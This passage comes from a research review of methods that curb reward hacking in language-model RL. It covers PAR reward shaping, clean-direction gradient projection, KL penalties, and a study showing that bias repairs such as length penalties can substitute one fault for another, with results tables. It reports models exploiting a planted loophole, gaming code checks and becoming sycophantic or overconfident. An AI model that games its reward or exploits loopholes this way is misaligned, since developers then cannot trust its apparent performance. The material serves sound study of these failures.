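### Putting a ceiling on the reward

Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, leave the reward model alone and change how its score enters training. Their method, Preference As Reward (PAR), uses

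$$r_{\text{PAR}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y_{\text{ref}})\big)$$

where $y_{\text{ref}}$ is a reference answer to the same prompt. This is the Bradley-Terry probability that people would prefer the new answer to the reference. It cannot exceed 1, and it flattens as the score rises. An answer that goes from level with the reference to one point ahead gains 0.23, while going from six points ahead to seven gains less than 0.002.

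The researchers trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model with PPO on UltraFeedback, a dataset labeled by GPT-4. DeepSeek-V3 compared the trained model's responses with those of the model before reinforcement learning. The win rates below are adjusted for length.

| Reward | Best checkpoint | End of one pass through the data |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary score | 70.5% | 0.1% |
| PAR | 69.4% | 70.8% |

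PAR kept the policy near its peak, which gives developers much more time to stop training, but that peak was no better than ordinary PPO's best. PAR preserves the reward model's ranking of answers to each prompt, so errors in that ranking were not enough to cause the collapse, and the size of the rewards also mattered.

One reason may be that PAR weakens the optimisation. The sigmoid's slope is never more than a quarter, so any difference between two scores shrinks at least fourfold relative to the KL penalty. Another explanation, from Fu and colleagues, is that very large rewards make it hard for PPO's value model to learn. In their test, the model trained with GRPO, which has no value model, did not hack the reward. Both explanations could be true, and a PPO run with the ordinary score and a KL penalty several times stronger would help to distinguish them.

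### Limiting how far the policy moves

Early stopping would have prevented the collapse of the ordinary PPO run, because the best checkpoint came earlier in the same run. The labels and the reward model did not change between that checkpoint and the collapse, so the collapse would not have happened without the extra training. But the proxy reward kept rising and could not show when to stop, so Fu and colleagues needed DeepSeek-V3's judgements to find the best checkpoint.

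The KL penalty also helped in their experiments, where raising $\beta$ from 0.01 to 0.1 increased the win rate. The necessary strength of the penalty depends on the reward. In the ensemble study with noisy labels, a single reward model needed $\beta = 0.2$ to prevent overoptimisation, and that penalty significantly reduced quality. The conservative ensembles needed only 0.01. A policy can therefore be optimised much more strongly when the reward has fewer exploitable errors.

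Penalising a policy's distance from the reference model discourages good changes as well as bad ones. In Beigi and colleagues' comparison, the KL-regularised policy was 13.8 points less sycophantic than ordinary PPO but also lost 9.1 points of helpfulness.

In *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026) instead restrict the direction in which training can change the model. Their preliminary study used mathematics problems with an automatic reward rather than human preferences. They planted a loophole in the prompts that let a 3-billion-parameter model earn the reward without solving the problem, and measured its true performance on a separate test without the loophole.

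Training changes each of the model's weight matrices, and singular value decomposition splits each matrix of changes into directions ordered by size. In runs without hacking, the largest direction stayed much the same between steps 20 and 80, with an average similarity of about 0.8. In runs with hacking, the similarity was roughly 0.2 lower, and in some layers it fell below 0.1.

The researchers therefore trained the model briefly on clean worked examples and recorded the largest few directions of change, $U$. During reinforcement learning, they replaced each gradient $G$ with

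$$G' = U \Lambda U^{\top} G$$

This keeps only the part of the update that lies in the recorded directions. The diagonal matrix $\Lambda$ weights each direction by its share of the clean change.

| Method | Peak true reward | After one pass | After two passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 0.505 | 0.190 | 0.00 |
| Penalty on large gradients | 0.509 | 0.39 | 0.00 |
| One clean direction | 0.522 | 0.516 | 0.514 |
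| Five clean directions | 0.530 | 0.518 | 0.529 |
| Ten clean directions | 0.541 | 0.532 | 0.510 |

The loophole was still there, so a faulty reward was not enough to cause hacking within two passes. The method may only delay hacking, though. With five or ten directions, the model avoided hacking until about step 200, shortly after the end of two passes, which the batch size implies take about 190 steps. With one direction, it had not reached the same level of hacking by step 400.

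The weights in $\Lambda$ add up to 1, so the projection shrinks gradients as well as redirecting them, and some of the benefit may come from slower learning. Projecting onto the same number of random directions would show how much the clean directions matter. The clean examples also help by showing the model how to do the task without the loophole.

### When one bias replaces another

A repair can remove one fault and make another worse. *Reward Bias Substitution* studies this problem for repairs that target a single feature, such as length. Researchers usually check such a repair on a fixed set of answers, the audit data, but optimisation then produces different answers, in which the features may be correlated differently.

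The paper classifies a repair by comparing a policy optimised on the original reward with one optimised on the repaired reward. The classification depends on whether true quality changed and whether any other unwanted feature shifted.

| True quality | No other unwanted feature shifts | Another unwanted feature shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Successful repair | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral substitution |
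| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

A separate category covers repairs whose outcome depends on which audit data the researchers used to design them.

The paper then proves that no score computed only from the audit data can distinguish a successful repair from contaminated success, substitution or overcorrection, even if the score uses the true quality of every audited answer. The proof uses four starting policies with the same audit data, original reward and repaired reward. Every audit score is therefore the same for all four, but optimisation leads to a different outcome for each.

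The covariance formula for sycophancy helps to explain why. Suppose a repair subtracts $a$ times the length $\ell$ from the reward. Under weak optimisation, the average of any other feature $g$ then differs from what it would have been without the repair by about

$$-\eta\, a\, \mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\mathrm{base}}}(g, \ell)$$

The covariance is calculated from the starting policy's answers, which may not resemble the audit data. If that policy's longer answers contain more hedging, penalising length will make it sound more confident. If its longer answers are also more accurate, accuracy will fall. If another policy's longer answers are only repetitive, the same penalty would improve them.

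Measuring the optimised policies solves the problem in principle. The paper proves that researchers can identify the outcome from true quality and the average of every unwanted feature, measured with and without the repair. In practice, they can track only the features they list, and they still need a way to judge true quality. The paper recommends tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy, and testing each repair on two or more starting policies.

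### A length penalty that made answers less accurate

The researchers also demonstrated harmful substitution in training. They trained Llama 3.2 3B Instruct with GRPO against a reward model fitted to preferences, and subtracted $\lambda$ points from the reward for every 100 tokens in the answer. They ran four random seeds for each of three values of $\lambda$, all with the same KL weight and number of steps.

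| Measure | Before training | No penalty | $\lambda = 4$ | $\lambda = 8$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence on TriviaQA | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |

Answers became shorter, as intended, and accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, did not change. But on TriviaQA, where the model has to produce the answer itself, accuracy fell by 15 points while stated confidence rose by 4, and confidence became a worse guide to which answers were right. A developer who checked only length and MMLU would have missed these problems. Sycophancy did not change significantly.

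Training without the penalty left accuracy and confidence where they started, so the penalty, which was added as a repair, was necessary for the decline. Neither the original reward nor the optimisation caused it by itself.

It is less clear that the model exchanged length for confidence. The gap between confidence and accuracy grew by 19 points, but 15 of those came from lost accuracy. The researchers argue that reward models favour confident answers and that a length penalty discourages hedging, but they did not test whether their reward model scored the trained policy's confident answers higher. Overcorrection could explain much of the result. Training without the penalty added only 12 tokens, so there was little padding to remove, and the strongest penalty pushed answers well below their original length. The accuracy estimate at $\lambda = 8$ is also imprecise, with a confidence interval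 from 29% to 52%.

A second experiment tested two published repairs for length bias by using five reward models to choose the best of 64 answers to each prompt. One repair fits a curve to scores and lengths across all prompts and subtracts it, which reduced the average strength of the correlation between length and reward from 0.316 to 0.037. But the reward models choose only among answers to the same prompt, and within prompts the average strength rose slightly, from 0.103 to 0.116. For two of the five reward models, answers selected with the repair lost slightly more often than they won against answers selected without it.

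The other repair, from Fein and colleagues, removes a direction associated with length from the reward model's activations. It improved the selected answers for four reward models and made them worse for the fifth.

### Thirty repairs, none certified

*Reward Bias Substitution* also surveys 30 published works on repairing preference-based training, and finds that none reports enough to establish a successful repair. In five, quality fell in at least one setting, though in two of these the drop appeared only when the researchers retested the repair. Twelve report better quality after optimisation but do not track enough other features to rule out substitution. For the other thirteen, including PRISM, the evidence does not isolate the repair's effect on an optimised policy's quality.

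Many of these repairs may still work, since a lack of evidence doesn't show that they fail. The standard is also demanding, because a repair that shifts another unwanted feature counts as contaminated even if it improves answers overall. The table applies the same questions to the repairs described above.

| Repair | Tested by optimising answers? | Unwanted features tracked after optimisation |
|---|---|---|
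| Counterfactual pairs | No | None |
| PRISM | Yes, with best-of-8 and DPO | Length |
| Conservative ensembles | Yes, with best-of-N and PPO | None in the main results |
| PAR | Yes, with PPO | Length |
| The Auditor | Yes, with PPO | Sycophancy, length and code gaming |
| Clean update directions | Yes, with reinforcement learning | Use of the planted loophole |

PAR's answers averaged 1,207 characters, up from 899 before reinforcement learning. The length-adjusted win rate suggests that they also got better, but it doesn't measure whether they became more confident or more flattering.

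The Auditor comes closest to meeting the standard. When Beigi and colleagues trained it only on sycophancy, it also reduced response length from 347 tokens under ordinary PPO to 178, and code gaming from 61.3% to 48.2%. If the model had replaced one of these three behaviors with another, at least one would have gotten worse. But Beigi and colleagues did not report confidence, and when they trained a Hacker only to game code, its sycophancy rate also rose, from 36.2% to 58.7%. If training one exploit can increase another, checking a short list of features may miss some of the damage.

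### What to track in audio

Repairs for speech generators have been only partly checked in this way. Wang and colleagues had listeners rate the voice trained with their more robust emotion classifier, but they did not count the clicks in its speech. Shin and colleagues' DPO avoided the monotone that GRPO had produced, but its character error rate was higher.

A fuller check would be to train one voice with the repair and one without it, then compare their clips on several features. The last column lists side effects that seem plausible but are untested.

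| Feature | How to measure it | Possible side effect of a repair |
|---|---|---|
| Pitch variation | Spread of pitch within each clip | A penalty on slow speech flattens the voice |
| Duration | Speaking rate and share of silence | A reward for lively pitch slows delivery |
| Artefacts | Blind counts of clicks, repeated sounds and cut-off endings | A penalty on long clips cuts off the last word |
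| Diversity | Differences between clips of the same text | A reward for imitating experts makes every reading alike |

A voice can pause too little or vary its pitch too much, so measurements of these features need to be compared with human recordings made for the same purpose. Listeners would still have to judge overall quality, and they would need to hear several clips from each voice to notice a loss of diversity.

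The covariance formula can also help predict a penalty's side effects with little effort. Before penalising slow speech, for example, a team could check whether the starting voice's slower clips have more varied pitch. If they do, the penalty will probably flatten the voice's pitch, at least under weak optimisation.

For music, the equivalent list would include chord variety and how well the music matches the prompt. For a model that answers questions about recordings, it should include accuracy when silence replaces the recording, because a repair that shortens the model's reasoning might also make it rely more on the question's wording.
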